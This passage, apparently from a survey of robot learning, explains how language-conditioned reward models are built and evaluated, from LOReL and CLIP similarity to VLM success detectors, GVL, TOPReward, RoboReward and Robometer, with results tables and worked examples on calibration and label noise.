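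1. It draws 200 random sequences of 20 commands.
2. The video model predicts the final image for each sequence.
3. The classifier compares each predicted image with the real first image and scores the change against the instruction.
4. The planner keeps the best 10% of the sequences and draws new ones that resemble them.
5. After three rounds, the robot carries out the best sequence.

This search is called the cross-entropy method. On the real robot, the planner tried 48 sequences of five commands in each round. The robot carried out the best sequence, took new pictures and planned again, until it had taken 30 steps. The classifier always compared each prediction with the first image of the episode.

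The classifier needs images and descriptions, so it could learn from recordings for which nobody saved the robot's commands. The video model needs images and commands, so even random motion is useful, and no one has to watch or describe it. A robot can therefore collect more data for the video model by itself, but teaching the classifier a new kind of task requires new descriptions.

Keeping the reward separate also helps when the physical conditions change. Bahdanau and colleagues tested this in their grid world by making the red squares immovable after training. Success on instructions that mentioned a red square fell from 98% to 52%. Further practice with the old reward model raised it to 69.3%, because finished arrangements still looked the same even though the ways of reaching them had changed. LOReL's video model is specific to one arm's commands. Its classifier doesn't take commands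 as input, but all its training images show the same arm.

### LOReL's results in simulation and on a desk

The simulated arm faced a table with a drawer, a tap and two mugs, and made random movements for 50,000 episodes. A program wrote the descriptions by comparing object positions before and after, which produced 2,311 different instructions. Over six tasks, LOReL succeeded in 56% of trials, more than 25% ahead of the next best method, behavioural cloning on the same data. Behavioural cloning does poorly here because it copies the recorded movements, and few random movements are useful to copy.

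Nair and colleagues then reworded the instructions, and also trained a version whose language network started from scratch.

| Instruction | With pretrained DistilBERT | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Original ("close drawer") | 56% | 40% |
| New verb ("shut drawer") | 51% | 33% |
| New noun ("close container") | 51% | 39% |
| New verb and noun ("shut container") | 47% | 17% |
| Volunteers' own wording | 46% | 21% |

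A classifier that used DistilBERT worked fairly well on sentences written by people, even though it was trained only on sentences generated by a program. It can relate "shut" to "close" because DistilBERT had already been trained on ordinary text.

The real robot was a Franka Panda arm at a desk with two drawers and a cabinet. Each single-task percentage below comes from ten trials. Loose positives are the extra image pairs from the first and last quarters of an episode.

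| Instruction | LOReL | Without reversed negatives | Without filtering | Without loose positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the left drawer | 90% | 30% | 70% | 30% |
| Open the right drawer | 40% | 0% | 20% | 30% |
| Move the stapler | 50% | 0% | 10% | 70% |
| Reach the marker | 70% | 70% | 0% | 10% |
| Reach the cabinet | 80% | 80% | 30% | 20% |
| Average | 66% | 36% | 26% | 32% |

Ten trials are too few to say much about a single task, since a robot with a true success rate of 40% would often succeed anywhere from two to six times. The totals are more informative. LOReL succeeded in 33 of 50 trials with reversed negatives and in 18 without them, a difference that chance would rarely produce. The whole difference came from the drawers and the stapler, where removing the reversed negatives cut successes from 18 in 30 to 3 in 30. Without them, the classifier may have given high scores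 whenever the gripper was near the right object, which is enough for reaching tasks but not for opening a drawer.

In simulation, removing the reversed negatives lowered success only from 56% to 55%, while removing the negatives from other episodes lowered it to 27%. Nair and colleagues attribute the contrast to the simulation's unchanging scene and much larger dataset. The amount of data may also explain part of the gap between the two drawers. The two most common wordings for opening the left drawer appeared 241 times in the filtered robot data, while those for the right drawer appeared 95 times.

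The criteria for success were lenient. The drawers started slightly open and had to move only another inch, and any movement of the stapler counted. When the instruction was "Open the small black and white drawer on the left fully", the robot succeeded in seven of ten trials. But the drawer still had to move only an inch, so the result is evidence that LOReL can handle a longer sentence, not that it responded to "fully".

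### Sentences and goal images

A goal image, a picture of how the scene should look at the end, can replace the sentence. The robot can compare it with its camera image without learning what any words mean. But someone has to produce the goal image, which Lynch and Sermanet consider often impractical outside simulation.

A goal image also specifies many irrelevant details. For example, a picture of a closed drawer shows where the mugs are and how the arm is positioned. Nair and colleagues gave their simulated robot goal images and had the planner minimise the pixel difference. The robot moved its arm to match the picture instead of moving the objects, and did about as well as with random commands. A learned measure of visual similarity worked better but was still about 30% behind LOReL.

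A sentence can leave out irrelevant details. "Pick up a marker" allows any marker on the desk, while a picture shows a particular one. But sentences often omit important details too, such as how far to open a drawer. *Rearrangement* (2020), which discusses ways to specify how a room should be arranged, notes that several final states usually fit the same sentence. Images also leave out details, such as where hidden objects should be.

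A learned reward fills these gaps from its training examples. In the grid world, "above" could mean anywhere higher up or only the next square up. Bahdanau and colleagues chose the next square, and the reward model learned this meaning from its examples. Similarly, LOReL learns how much opening counts as "open" from the recordings that annotators described with that word.

When a fixed number of recordings is spread over more wordings, each wording has fewer examples. *DAIL* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) showed the effect of this with an agent that had ten possible destinations, 1,024 recorded attempts and between 1 and 512 instructions. At 512, each instruction had only two recordings. The agent did well with fewer than 16 instructions, but its success rate fell sharply as the number grew, and doubling the size of the network didn't solve the problem. But the instructions were arbitrary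 numbers, so the agent couldn't tell in advance which ones meant the same place. With real sentences, a pretrained language model can supply some of that information, as it did for LOReL.

Rough sketches are a compromise between images and words, since they can show where things should go without specifying every pixel. In tests with ambiguous instructions or distracting objects, human judges in *RT-Sketch* (2024) rated a policy that follows sketches about twice as high for spatial precision as policies that follow sentences or goal images.

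### Why two images can't express "slowly"

LOReL can't represent instructions about how the robot should move. Suppose a robot slams a drawer in one episode and closes it slowly in another. Both episodes start and end with the same images, first of an open drawer and then of a closed one, so the classifier gives "close the drawer slowly" the same final score in both. More training data can't fix this, because the classifier's inputs are identical. A policy trained to maximise the sum of scores over an episode would do best by slamming the drawer, since every step with the drawer closed adds to the total. "Move in a circle" is just as hard to score, because the arm ends where it began.

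Nair and colleagues suggest training on full video clips instead. PixL2R already took a sequence of frames, but its tasks didn't depend on the path the robot took, and it did about as well when Goyal and colleagues gave it only the last frame. A reward model would also need descriptions that mention how the robot moved, and most robot datasets have few of these.

In *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) study robot policies and distinguish instructions about what to do from instructions about how to do it, such as which end of a carrot to grasp. When a simulated robot failed, they had a VLM write a correction, added it to the instruction and repeated the attempt. For three general-purpose VLAs, 13% of the failed attempts then succeeded, compared with 12% when the correction was deliberately reversed and 28% when the robot tried again with a different random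 seed and no correction.

Park and colleagues suspected that the cause was training data in which one sentence covers a whole episode. They had a language model write a separate sentence for each segment of 43,771 recorded episodes, and trained the VLAs with these sentences. In about 84% of episodes, the robot then moved further in the direction a correction named than it did under the opposite correction. Without the new sentences, the figure was about 53%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

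But retraining on the new sentences didn't consistently raise task success. In a harder test, the instruction specified which way to go around an invisible barrier, and no model ever followed it. The retrained models also did no better than chance when told which end of an object to grasp or on which half of a towel to place it. Most of the new sentences described directions of movement, and very few mentioned where to grasp or place an object. These experiments tested policies, but a reward model trained on descriptions such as "open the left drawer" would have just as few examples of how to carry out a task.

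## Using pretrained vision-language models as the reward without further training

LOReL could score new attempts only because crowd workers had described thousands of recordings from the same robot. A vision-language model has already learned from captioned web images what an open drawer looks like. If the model can score a robot's attempts without further training, nobody has to describe robot recordings, and a new task requires only a new sentence. Researchers have tried to get a reward from such models by measuring how well an image matches the task description, asking whether the task succeeded, asking which of two images is closer to the goal, and estimating progress through a video.

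### Matching an image to a sentence

The simplest approach rewards the robot at every step with the cosine similarity between CLIP's vectors for the current camera image and for a sentence describing the goal. Mahmoudieh, Pathak and Darrell (2022), in *Zero-Shot Reward Specification via Grounded Natural Language*, tried nearly this in simulation. For an upside-down pendulum, the score rose as the pole came upright. For "yellow object close to a blue object", it rose as the objects approached each other but dropped for the image in which they were closest. A robot trained on such scores failed to learn pushing, stacking or placing. CLIP identified the objects in a picture well but judged their relative positions poorly.

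To fix this, Mahmoudieh and colleagues trained the model further. A program used CLIP to locate each named object and wrote captions such as "red block on top of yellow block" from the coordinates. The researchers then trained a new reward model on these captions. The resulting reward worked as well as one computed from the objects' true positions. Nobody had to label images by hand, but the method required training on images of the robot's own scene.

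CLIP can rank two images correctly but give them very close scores. Suppose each vector had only three numbers, for how much the scene resembles a cabinet, how far its left drawer is open, and everything else, such as the lighting. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers without such clear meanings. Let the text "a cabinet with its left drawer open" have the vector g = (0.8, 0.6, 0).

| Image | Vector | Cosine similarity | With a baseline correction |
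|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer closed | (0.90, 0.30, 0.32) | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Drawer open | (0.70, 0.60, 0.39) | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Drawer open, in shadow | (0.60, 0.50, 0.62) | 0.78 | 1.00 |

The scores for the first two images differ by only 0.02, although only the second shows success. A shadow changes the score more than opening the drawer does, lowering it by 0.14. Over 100 steps without discounting, a robot that never touches the drawer collects a total reward of 90, and one that opens it halfway through the episode collects 91. If opening the drawer ended the episode, the successful robot would collect only 45, less than if it had stood still.

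The last column uses a correction by Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*. The user writes a second sentence, the baseline, which describes the scene without the goal. Here it is "a cabinet", with the vector b = (1, 0, 0). Let s be the image vector, with all three vectors scaled to length 1, and let L be the line through b and g. The reward is then

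R = 1 − ½ |α · proj_L(s) + (1 − α) · s − g|²

where proj_L(s) is the point on the line closest to s. With α = 0 this is the ordinary cosine similarity. With α = 1, as in the table, only the position along the line from baseline to goal counts. The gap between closed and open grows to 0.05, and the shadow no longer matters. But the line can also leave out something relevant, so Rocamonde and colleagues treat α as a setting to tune. They found that most intermediate values worked better than 0 or 1.

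Their best-known results didn't use the correction. A simulated humanoid learned poses from single sentences such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". One of the researchers watched 100 attempts at each pose and counted an attempt as a success if the humanoid held the pose for at least half the steps. The humanoid succeeded in every attempt at kneeling, standing up, raising its arms, doing the splits and sitting in a lotus position. It succeeded in 64% of attempts at putting its hands on its hips, but in none at crossing its arms or standing on one leg. CLIP represents crossed arms much like ordinary standing, and the humanoid's round feet may make it impossible to balance on one leg.

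These results depended heavily on the images and the model. In the simulator's original graphics, the humanoid knelt successfully in 36% of attempts. More realistic textures raised this to 91%, and a better camera position to 100%. With any of three smaller CLIP models, the humanoid never learned to kneel.

Manipulation is harder because the visible differences are often small. *Preference VLM* (2025) plots the similarity score during an expert's demonstration and finds that it only partly tracks the expert's progress. *RoboCLIP* (2023) compares a video of the whole episode with the sentence and gives a single reward at the end, but its robots then trained further on the true task reward. *Reward-Zero* (2026) subtracts a baseline penalty from CLIP's score and adds the result to a hand-designed dense reward. CLIP's main remaining advantage is speed. It takes about 5 milliseconds per image,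 compared with about 2 seconds when a VLM has to write a caption first.

### Asking whether the task succeeded

A VLM that generates text can judge whether a robot succeeded at a task, as SayCan's human raters did. In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) gave the VLM Flamingo a short clip and a question of the form "Did the robot successfully…?" The answer "yes" becomes a reward of 1 and "no" becomes 0.

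At the time, pretrained vision-language models didn't work as rewards without further training. On videos of people doing everyday tasks, Flamingo's accuracy was 50%, the same as guessing, and four worked examples raised it only to 52%. Du and colleagues therefore trained it on human judgments, which for their robot meant labelling 101,789 demonstrations for each of six tasks. The pretraining still helped with changes in the scene. When they switched cameras, the trained Flamingo's accuracy fell by 5 to 8 percentage points, while that of specialised classifiers fell by 12 to 48.

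Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, got a yes-or-no reward from CLIP without training it further. They compared the image with the intended goal and with a list of other goals. With u for the image's vector and v for the intended goal's, both scaled to length 1, the estimated probability that the image shows the intended goal is

p = exp(u · v / τ) / Σ exp(u · v′ / τ)

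The sum runs over all the goals v′, including the intended one, and the reward is 1 if p exceeds a threshold. Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.92 with "left drawer open" and 0.90 with "left drawer closed", the only other goal. With the temperature τ set to 0.01, p is 0.88. With τ = 0.1, it is 0.55. Comparing sentences can make a small difference in similarity usable as a reward, but someone has to choose the other goals, the temperature and the threshold.

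Baumli and colleagues trained agents in a simulated house and on an emulated Android phone, and found that larger CLIP models gave better rewards. Wording also mattered on the phone, where "Screenshot of [app] on Android" worked better than "Open [app]", probably because web captions describe pictures instead of giving commands. For a robot, "a cabinet with its left drawer open" may likewise work better than "open the left drawer".

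Current VLMs are much better than Flamingo at judging whether a robot succeeded, but they are still unreliable. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,197 robot attempts from 14 sources. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) of 0.77, where guessing gives 0.50. The models did well when success depended on which object had moved, but none exceeded 0.60 on assembly tasks where parts had to make contact. When the evidence was ambiguous, they tended to answer that the robot had succeeded. Longer reasoning didn't help, but cropping the video to the relevant area added about two percentage points.

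When a robot has just started to learn and rarely succeeds, a VLM with an accuracy of 0.77 can give most of its rewards to failures. If the robot succeeds in 2% of 1,000 attempts and the VLM misjudges 23% of both successes and failures, the VLM rewards about 15 of the 20 successes and 225 of the 980 failures. Only about 6% of the rewards then go to successes, even before the policy has learned to exploit the VLM's mistakes.

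### Asking which of two images is better

It is often easier to say which of two drawers is further open than to give each a score. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RL-VLM-F*, used this idea to train a reward from a VLM's comparisons:

1. The robot practises with the current reward, which starts out random, and stores its camera images.
2. A program picks random pairs of images and asks the VLM to describe how well each one meets the written goal.
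3. A second prompt turns the description into a label: the first image is better, the second is better, or there is no clear difference. The program discards pairs with no clear difference.
4. A small network learns to give each image a score r that fits the labels.
5. The program recalculates the rewards for all the stored practice, and the cycle starts again.

The scores come from the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to turn comparisons into numbers:

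P(image 1 is better than image 0) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₀) + exp(r₁))

If two images score 3 and 1, the first has an 88% chance of being preferred. Training adjusts the scores to make the VLM's actual choices more probable. Only differences between scores matter, since adding 10 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. The VLM needs no further training, but each task needs its own reward network.

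Wang and colleagues tested this method on seven simulated tasks, including opening a drawer, folding a cloth and straightening a rope. It beat every alternative that used only images and a sentence describing the task. On six tasks, it did at least as well as training on comparisons computed from the simulator's true reward. CLIP similarity solved only the easiest task, balancing a pole.

Asking the VLM for a score between 0 and 1 also worked less well. For the drawer, the reward network trained on these scores output 0 at every step, probably because the VLM had rated most of the images 0.

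The comparisons were more accurate when the two images showed very different amounts of progress, so small improvements are hard to reward. For the drawer and two other tasks, Wang and colleagues also made the robot invisible in the images so that the VLM would compare only the objects. This is easy in a simulator, but software would have to erase the arm from real camera images.

### Why shuffled frames give better progress estimates

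Unlike a single image, a video shows how a scene changes. *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (Ma, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) introduced Generative Value Learning (GVL), which gives a VLM an instruction and 30 frames from a video of the robot. The VLM then writes a completion percentage for each frame.

When the frames are in their normal order, the percentages tend to rise steadily whatever the robot does. If a drawer opens halfway and then slides shut, the VLM can still output 10%, 20%, 30% and so on, because later frames usually show more progress and it can produce a plausible answer from the frame order alone.

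GVL therefore shuffles the frames, so the VLM has to judge progress from what each frame shows. A closed drawer near the end of the video should then get about the same percentage as a closed drawer near the beginning. GVL keeps the first frame in place as a reference point, because the shuffled frames of a drawer opening could otherwise be the same as those of a drawer closing.

To test the estimates, Ma and colleagues sorted the frames by their estimated percentages and measured the rank correlation with the true order. This correlation is 1 for a perfect match, about 0 for no relation and −1 for the reverse order. On demonstrations by Google's RT-1 robot, GVL averaged 0.74, while asking about each frame separately averaged −0.08. On 250 harder tasks for a two-armed robot, GVL's median was only 0.12. Adding one solved example to the prompt raised the median to 0.37, and videos of people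 doing the task also helped.

Correlations were usually lower for failed attempts than for successful ones when the frames were shuffled, but about the same when they weren't. With shuffling, Ma and colleagues could therefore count an attempt as a success if its correlation exceeded 0.5. This rule was right 71% of the time in simulation, compared with 62% for asking the same VLM whether the task had succeeded. It can still mistake a failure for a success if, for example, the robot smoothly opens a drawer halfway and stops, because the frames are easy to put in order even though the task is unfinished.

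GVL's effect on real robots was mixed. Ma and colleagues trained a policy to imitate human demonstrations, using GVL to give more weight to the steps that made the most progress. The policy did better than ordinary imitation on four of seven tasks, the same on one and worse on two. In the drawer-opening task, successes fell from 6 in 10 trials to 4, because the overhead camera didn't show the drawer's movement clearly enough.

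### TOPReward and the probability of "True"

GVL worked well with large commercial VLMs but poorly with open ones. Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, suspected that the open models understood the videos but were bad at writing consistent numbers. Their method doesn't ask for any. The prompt states that the video shows a robot completing the task and asks whether this is true. The reward is the logarithm of the probability the VLM assigns to the answer "True":

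r_t = log p("True" | frames 1 to t, ℓ)

A probability of 0.01 gives −4.6, a probability of 0.5 gives −0.7, and certainty gives 0. Repeating the calculation for longer and longer parts of the video produces a progress curve. The frames stay in order, but the VLM scores each part separately, so it can't simply output a rising list of percentages.

Chen and colleagues also built ManiRewardBench, a benchmark of 130 real tasks on four robot platforms. The tasks range from picking up a cube to folding a towel and pouring tea. The progress test uses 497 successful episodes from 113 of the tasks. The table gives the average rank correlation on those episodes and on 33 datasets from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of recordings from many robots. It also includes Robometer, a reward model trained on robot data, for comparison.

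| Method | Model | ManiRewardBench | Open X-Embodiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GVL | Molmo2-8B | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| TOPReward | Molmo2-8B | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| GVL | Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| TOPReward | Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Robometer | Trained 4B model | 0.86 | 0.84 |

With Gemini 2.5 Pro, GVL scored 0.57 on Open X-Embodiment and TOPReward scored 0.43. Google's interface puts every prompt into a chat format, which may explain part of the gap. Adding a chat format to the prompt lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's average correlation on three of the benchmark's datasets from 0.95 to 0.50.

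A VLM could produce a high correlation without using the instruction if it scored longer videos higher. To test this, Chen and colleagues paired successful videos with instructions for other tasks. The average score fell from −1.68 to −5.04, which means the typical probability of "True" fell by a factor of about 29.

TOPReward was then used to train a real robot arm. As with GVL, the training gave more weight to demonstration steps that raised the TOPReward score. Over ten trials per task, the arm improved on all six tasks, and its total task score rose from 28.7 to 40.7 out of 60, with partial credit for completed subtasks. Its score rose from 7 to 10 for picking up a cube and from 6 to 9 for putting it in a cup. These results are evidence that TOPReward can improve imitation, but they don't show that a robot can learn by trial and error from it alone.

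### Good ordering is not calibration

A score is calibrated if the same number means the same thing in every episode, for example that 0.8 always means the task is 80% complete. Rank correlation can't test this because it only measures order within one episode. Suppose TOPReward gives these scores at the start, middle and end of two attempts:

| Attempt | Raw scores | Rescaled to run from 0 to 1 |
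|---|---|---|
| Drawer opens | −6.0, −3.0, −1.0 | 0, 0.6, 1 |
| Drawer stays closed | −6.5, −6.2, −6.0 | 0, 0.6, 1 |

Both attempts have a rank correlation of 1, and their scores are identical after the rescaling that Chen and colleagues use to draw progress curves. Rescaling also requires the lowest and highest scores of the finished episode, so it can't provide a reward while the robot is still moving. The raw scores can, and in this example they show that only one drawer opened.

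*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in a larger test of 27 reward models, both trained and untrained, on 1,117 videos of real robots. The best final scores ranked whole attempts well enough to choose or filter recordings. But scores during an attempt tracked how much of the attempt had elapsed more closely than the actual state of the task, and no model's output showed when the camera had missed the decisive moment.

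Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, likewise advise against treating the output of an untrained VLM as a calibrated reward. Each method needs its own conversion:

| Method | Raw output | What it needs before use |
|---|---|---|
| Image-text similarity | A number, often in a narrow range | A description of the finished scene, and often a baseline or threshold |
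| Similarity compared across goals | A probability for the intended goal | Other goals, a temperature and a threshold |
| Success question | Yes or no | A check of how often each answer is wrong |
| Pairwise comparison | The better of two images | A reward network trained for each task |
| GVL | A percentage for each frame | The whole video, and a correlation threshold to detect success |
| TOPReward | The log probability of "True" | Differences between steps to weight demonstrations, or a threshold to detect success |

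Choosing a success threshold can be hard even when the scores rank attempts very well. With Qwen3-VL-8B, a randomly chosen success scored higher than a randomly chosen failure 94% of the time on 279 attempts from ManiRewardBench. This score combined TOPReward with a yes-or-no question, using the whole set of attempts to put both on a common scale. A robot judging a single new attempt doesn't have such a set, so someone must fix the scale and the threshold beforehand.

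How much calibration matters also depends on how the robot uses the score. If a separate signal reliably detects success, a progress score can serve as the potential in Ng and colleagues' shaping rule, so its mistakes don't change which policy is best. If the VLM's score is the only reward, the robot learns whatever earns the highest score, whether or not that completes the task.

### Labels saved and work that remains

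Using a VLM without further training removes the largest labelling task in the earlier methods. Nobody has to write thousands of descriptions, as people did for LOReL, or watch every practice episode, as SayCan's raters did.

People still have to check whether the scores are right. For ManiRewardBench, annotators marked when each subtask began and ended, and 156 of the benchmark's 653 episodes come from a separate collection for testing failure detection. Rocamonde and colleagues relied on people to judge the humanoid's poses, because the simulator provided a reward only for standing up. A team with a new robot needs some labelled successes and failures of its own, since a change of camera, prompt format or task can make a reliable score useless.

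The robot still needs data to learn its movements. In the TOPReward experiments, the policy started with 200 hours of recordings from the same type of arm, and each new task required another 50 demonstrations. RL-VLM-F replaced the human judge, but its simulated robots still had to learn each task by trial and error.

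## Reward models trained on large robot datasets

Scores from a VLM that hasn't been fine-tuned are hard to compare across episodes and least reliable where success depends on contact. In 2025 and 2026, the main remedy was to fine-tune a VLM on robot video, so that one model can score progress on any instruction and for many robots. LOReL's classifier did this for a single arm after training on a few thousand recordings. The newer models train on between 16,000 and a million recordings.

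### What successes alone teach

Researchers collect most robot recordings to train policies by imitation, so they keep the attempts that worked. Open X-Embodiment contains about a million demonstrations from 22 kinds of robot, and *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) treats every episode drawn from it as a success.

The easiest way to label progress in a successful recording is by elapsed time, since nobody has to watch the video. If a robot opens the left drawer in a ten-second video, the frame at three seconds gets 0.3 and the last frame gets 1. But a model can then do well in training by learning what late frames look like, for example an arm stretched out over the furniture. It can also ignore the instruction, because every training video shows the task its instruction describes. Such a model could give rising scores to a robot that opens the right-hand drawer instead of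 the left, or to one whose gripper has slipped off the handle.

Lee and colleagues trained a VLM with 4 billion parameters to score attempts from 1 (no success) to 5 (complete). When all its Open X-Embodiment examples were successes, its scores were off by 1.45 points on average, worse than the 1.03 for the same VLM without any reward training. The training data did include real failures, but all from one robot platform. The trained model's error on that platform was 0.80, so what it had learned about failure there didn't carry over to the other robots.

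### Making failures from one drawer video

Researchers can turn a video of a robot completing a task into examples of failure without filming anything new. For example, the robot in a ten-second video might grip a drawer's handle at second 5, have the drawer open at second 9, and then withdraw its arm.

| Change | Training example | Label | How the label can be false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewind it | The video plays to second 8, then backwards to second 5, so the drawer slides shut again | Progress rises to 0.8, then falls to 0.5 | Rewinding the last second only moves the arm, but progress still falls |
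| Cut it short | The video stops at second 5 | Partial progress | A cut at second 9 already shows an open drawer |
| Swap the instruction | The whole video, with "open the right drawer" | No success | The new sentence may also fit the video, as "open the top drawer" might |
| Compare two attempts | The video, next to one in which the gripper slips | The first is better | The supposed failure may be a success that someone mislabelled |

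ReWiND, a 2025 reward model, predicts progress with a small network. Its central idea is rewinding videos to imitate a robot undoing its own work, which happens often in trial-and-error learning. But some rewound videos show impossible events, such as a dropped block rising back into the gripper.

Labels based on time also go wrong at the end of a recording, because operators often stop recording only after the arm has returned to its resting position. In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) watched ten videos from each dataset and marked when the task was done. They used this to set one cutoff per dataset and changed all labels after it to 1. This took about two minutes per dataset, and the cutoffs ranged from 70% to 100% of a recording's length. Unusually fast or slow demonstrations still get some wrong labels, because the cutoff is the same for the whole dataset.

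RoboReward uses cutting and instruction swapping. For the swaps, GPT-5 mini describes a video and plans alternative commands that the video would fulfil to different degrees. A smaller language model writes one command for each score from 1 to 4, and GPT-5 mini checks the results. For example, when a video shows a robot putting a pepper in a pot, "clean the pot on the stove" earns no credit, while "place pepper in the shelf" earns partial credit. The partial credit is debatable, because the pepper may be no closer to the shelf than before.

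Even "left" can cause false labels. The checking prompt defines left and right relative to the robot's base, or to the camera if the base is out of view. When the camera faces the robot, these two rules give opposite answers.

Liang and colleagues' model, Robometer, adds comparisons between attempts. These help because it's often unclear how much progress a failed attempt made, but clear that a success was better. The comparisons still depend on correct outcome labels. Liang and colleagues filtered out 45% of the recordings from one source, in which a VLM had chosen the tasks and judged the outcomes. Robometer also pairs videos of different tasks and assigns zero progress to the one that doesn't match the instruction. If two datasets describe the same task in different words, this can mislabel a success as a failure.

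### RoboReward's five-point scale

Lee and colleagues chose their scale after an experiment on three simulated tasks. Policies learned faster from a model trained to predict progress than from one trained to predict success or failure. Five levels of progress worked about as well as a continuous score, and people can apply five levels more consistently.

The score depends only on the state at the end of the episode, so, like LOReL's comparison of two images, it can't reward closing a drawer slowly. On the five-point scale, 1 means no relevant change, 2 means a small one, 3 means good progress that misses a major requirement or several smaller ones, 4 means that one minor requirement is missing, and 5 means that everything is done.

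The training set has 45,072 examples. Up to 1,200 episodes come from each dataset in Open X-Embodiment, and the rest come from RoboArena, a collection of policy tests in which people scored each attempt. The benchmark has another 2,831 examples, with task descriptions that don't appear in training. One person checked each benchmark example and discarded it if the score was wrong. The checkers saw GPT-5 mini's explanation of the proposed score, which may have made them more likely to accept the score.

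RoboReward 8B had the lowest mean error of 22 models, at 0.665, followed by GPT-5 mini at 0.691. The VLM that RoboReward 8B was trained from had an error of 0.892, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had 0.902. For comparison, always answering 3 would give an error of 1.2 if the five scores were equally common. GPT-5 mini did better than the larger GPT-5 (0.811), possibly because GPT-5 mini was used to help make the labels.

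The averages hide large differences between datasets:

| Robot and tasks | RoboReward 8B | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One xArm, picking and placing | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Two xArms, handling a towel | 1.39 | 1.59 | 1.37 |
| Franka, toy blocks and drawers | 0.47 | 1.08 | 1.11 |
| Franka, setting a table and making coffee | 1.20 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Franka, RoboArena's varied tasks | 0.77 | 0.86 | 1.03 |

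RoboReward's error ranges from 0.47 to 1.20 across datasets that use the same Franka arm, so the robot's body can't be the only reason the error varies. Camera position, scene and task also differ between these datasets. Most of them contribute fewer than 100 test examples, and the overall average gives each dataset equal weight.

The artificial failures account for much of RoboReward's success. Adding them lowered the smaller 4B model's error from 1.45 to 0.85, or to 1.08 when only the shortened videos were left out. This comparison somewhat favours the method, because the same process generated most of the benchmark's failures outside RoboArena.

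A test on a real WidowX arm is more independent. Lee and colleagues started with a policy that rarely succeeded and improved it with DSRL, an algorithm that leaves the policy unchanged and learns which noise to feed into it. The policy received a picture of the goal, so the task description affected training only through the reward model, which scored each episode at its end. Each success rate comes from 20 trials.

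| Source of the reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model trained specifically to reason about robots, made mistakes that a person would easily catch. It gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt that left the drawer closed and 2 out of 5 to one that opened it. It also gave full marks when the monkey was still hanging above the towel. When Lee and colleagues asked it to describe the closed-drawer video, it got the objects right but added a firm grip on the handle and a successful pull, apparently filling in what usually happens.

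### Robometer's million recordings

Robometer's training set contains 1,059,370 recordings from 21 kinds of robot, along with videos of people. One attempt can be counted more than once, because it can appear from several camera angles and long recordings also appear in pieces. About 140,000 recordings come from datasets that mix successes and failures, and nearly three quarters of those are simulated.

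The model starts from a 4-billion-parameter VLM. Its training minimises the sum of three losses:

L = L_progress + L_preference + L_success

The progress loss compares the model's estimate for each frame with a label based on elapsed time. To make this estimate, the model assigns probabilities to ten bins covering the range from 0 to 1 and takes the weighted average. The preference loss is −log q, where q is the probability that the model assigned to the better of two videos. Both videos have eight frames, so the model can't use length as a sign of quality. The success loss trains a separate yes-or-no prediction for each frame, which can later be used to end an episode automatically.

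For failed attempts without a progress score, only the comparison provides a label. Liang and colleagues tested how much this helps on recordings from three universities, with new scenes and some robots absent from the training data. The first column of the table gives the correlation between score and elapsed time in successful videos. The second column shows how well the final scores rank failed, partly successful and successful attempts, from −1 if every pair is reversed to 1 if every pair is in the right order.

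| Model | Correlation with time | Ranking of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| ReWiND's network, trained on the same million recordings | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| RoboReward 8B | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Robometer, progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| Robometer, with comparisons | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Robometer, with comparisons and failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 |

The first column barely changes across the three versions of Robometer while the second doubles, so a test on successful videos alone would have missed almost the entire benefit. ReWiND's poor result comes from its small network rather than from rewinding, since removing rewound videos from Robometer's training lowered the ranking score from 0.64 to 0.48, more than removing any other kind of comparison.

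Robometer works on some robots it was not trained on, though not equally well. Its ranking score was 0.87 for the SO-101, a small arm, and 0.48 for a pair of Koch arms. In another test, with 100 attempts by a Franka arm in new scenes, it detected 77% of failures on average across seven tasks but wrongly marked 30% of successes as failures. It can also miss early events in a long task because it receives few frames, and it cannot detect contact forces until they have a visible effect.

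### The wrong object in a cluttered scene

Liang and colleagues also used the reward models to train a Franka arm to take a bowl out of a dish rack and put it on a cluttered table. The reward model scored the attempts and determined when one counted as a success. With Robometer, the success rate rose from 20% to 85% in about 40 minutes of practice. With RoboReward, it reached 55%.

RoboReward signalled success 51 times during training, and 45 of those signals were wrong. It often gave 5 out of 5 when the robot had moved the wrong object. Robometer signalled success 18 times and was right every time. RoboReward was at a disadvantage because it was designed to score finished episodes. Here it also scored unfinished ones, and a single mistaken 5 ended the attempt. In a second task, putting corn in a pot and then putting on the lid, RoboReward often counted corn dropped beside the pot as a success.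 Training with RoboReward did not improve the success rate, while training with Robometer raised it from 20% to 70%.

A reward model learns to use the instruction only if the training scenes allow several tasks. If a scene has only one drawer and nothing else to move, the model can infer the task from the image alone. As with PixL2R, mismatched instructions don't help much if they name objects that aren't in the scene. The most useful example pairs the instruction "open the right drawer" with a video in which both drawers are visible but only the left one opens.

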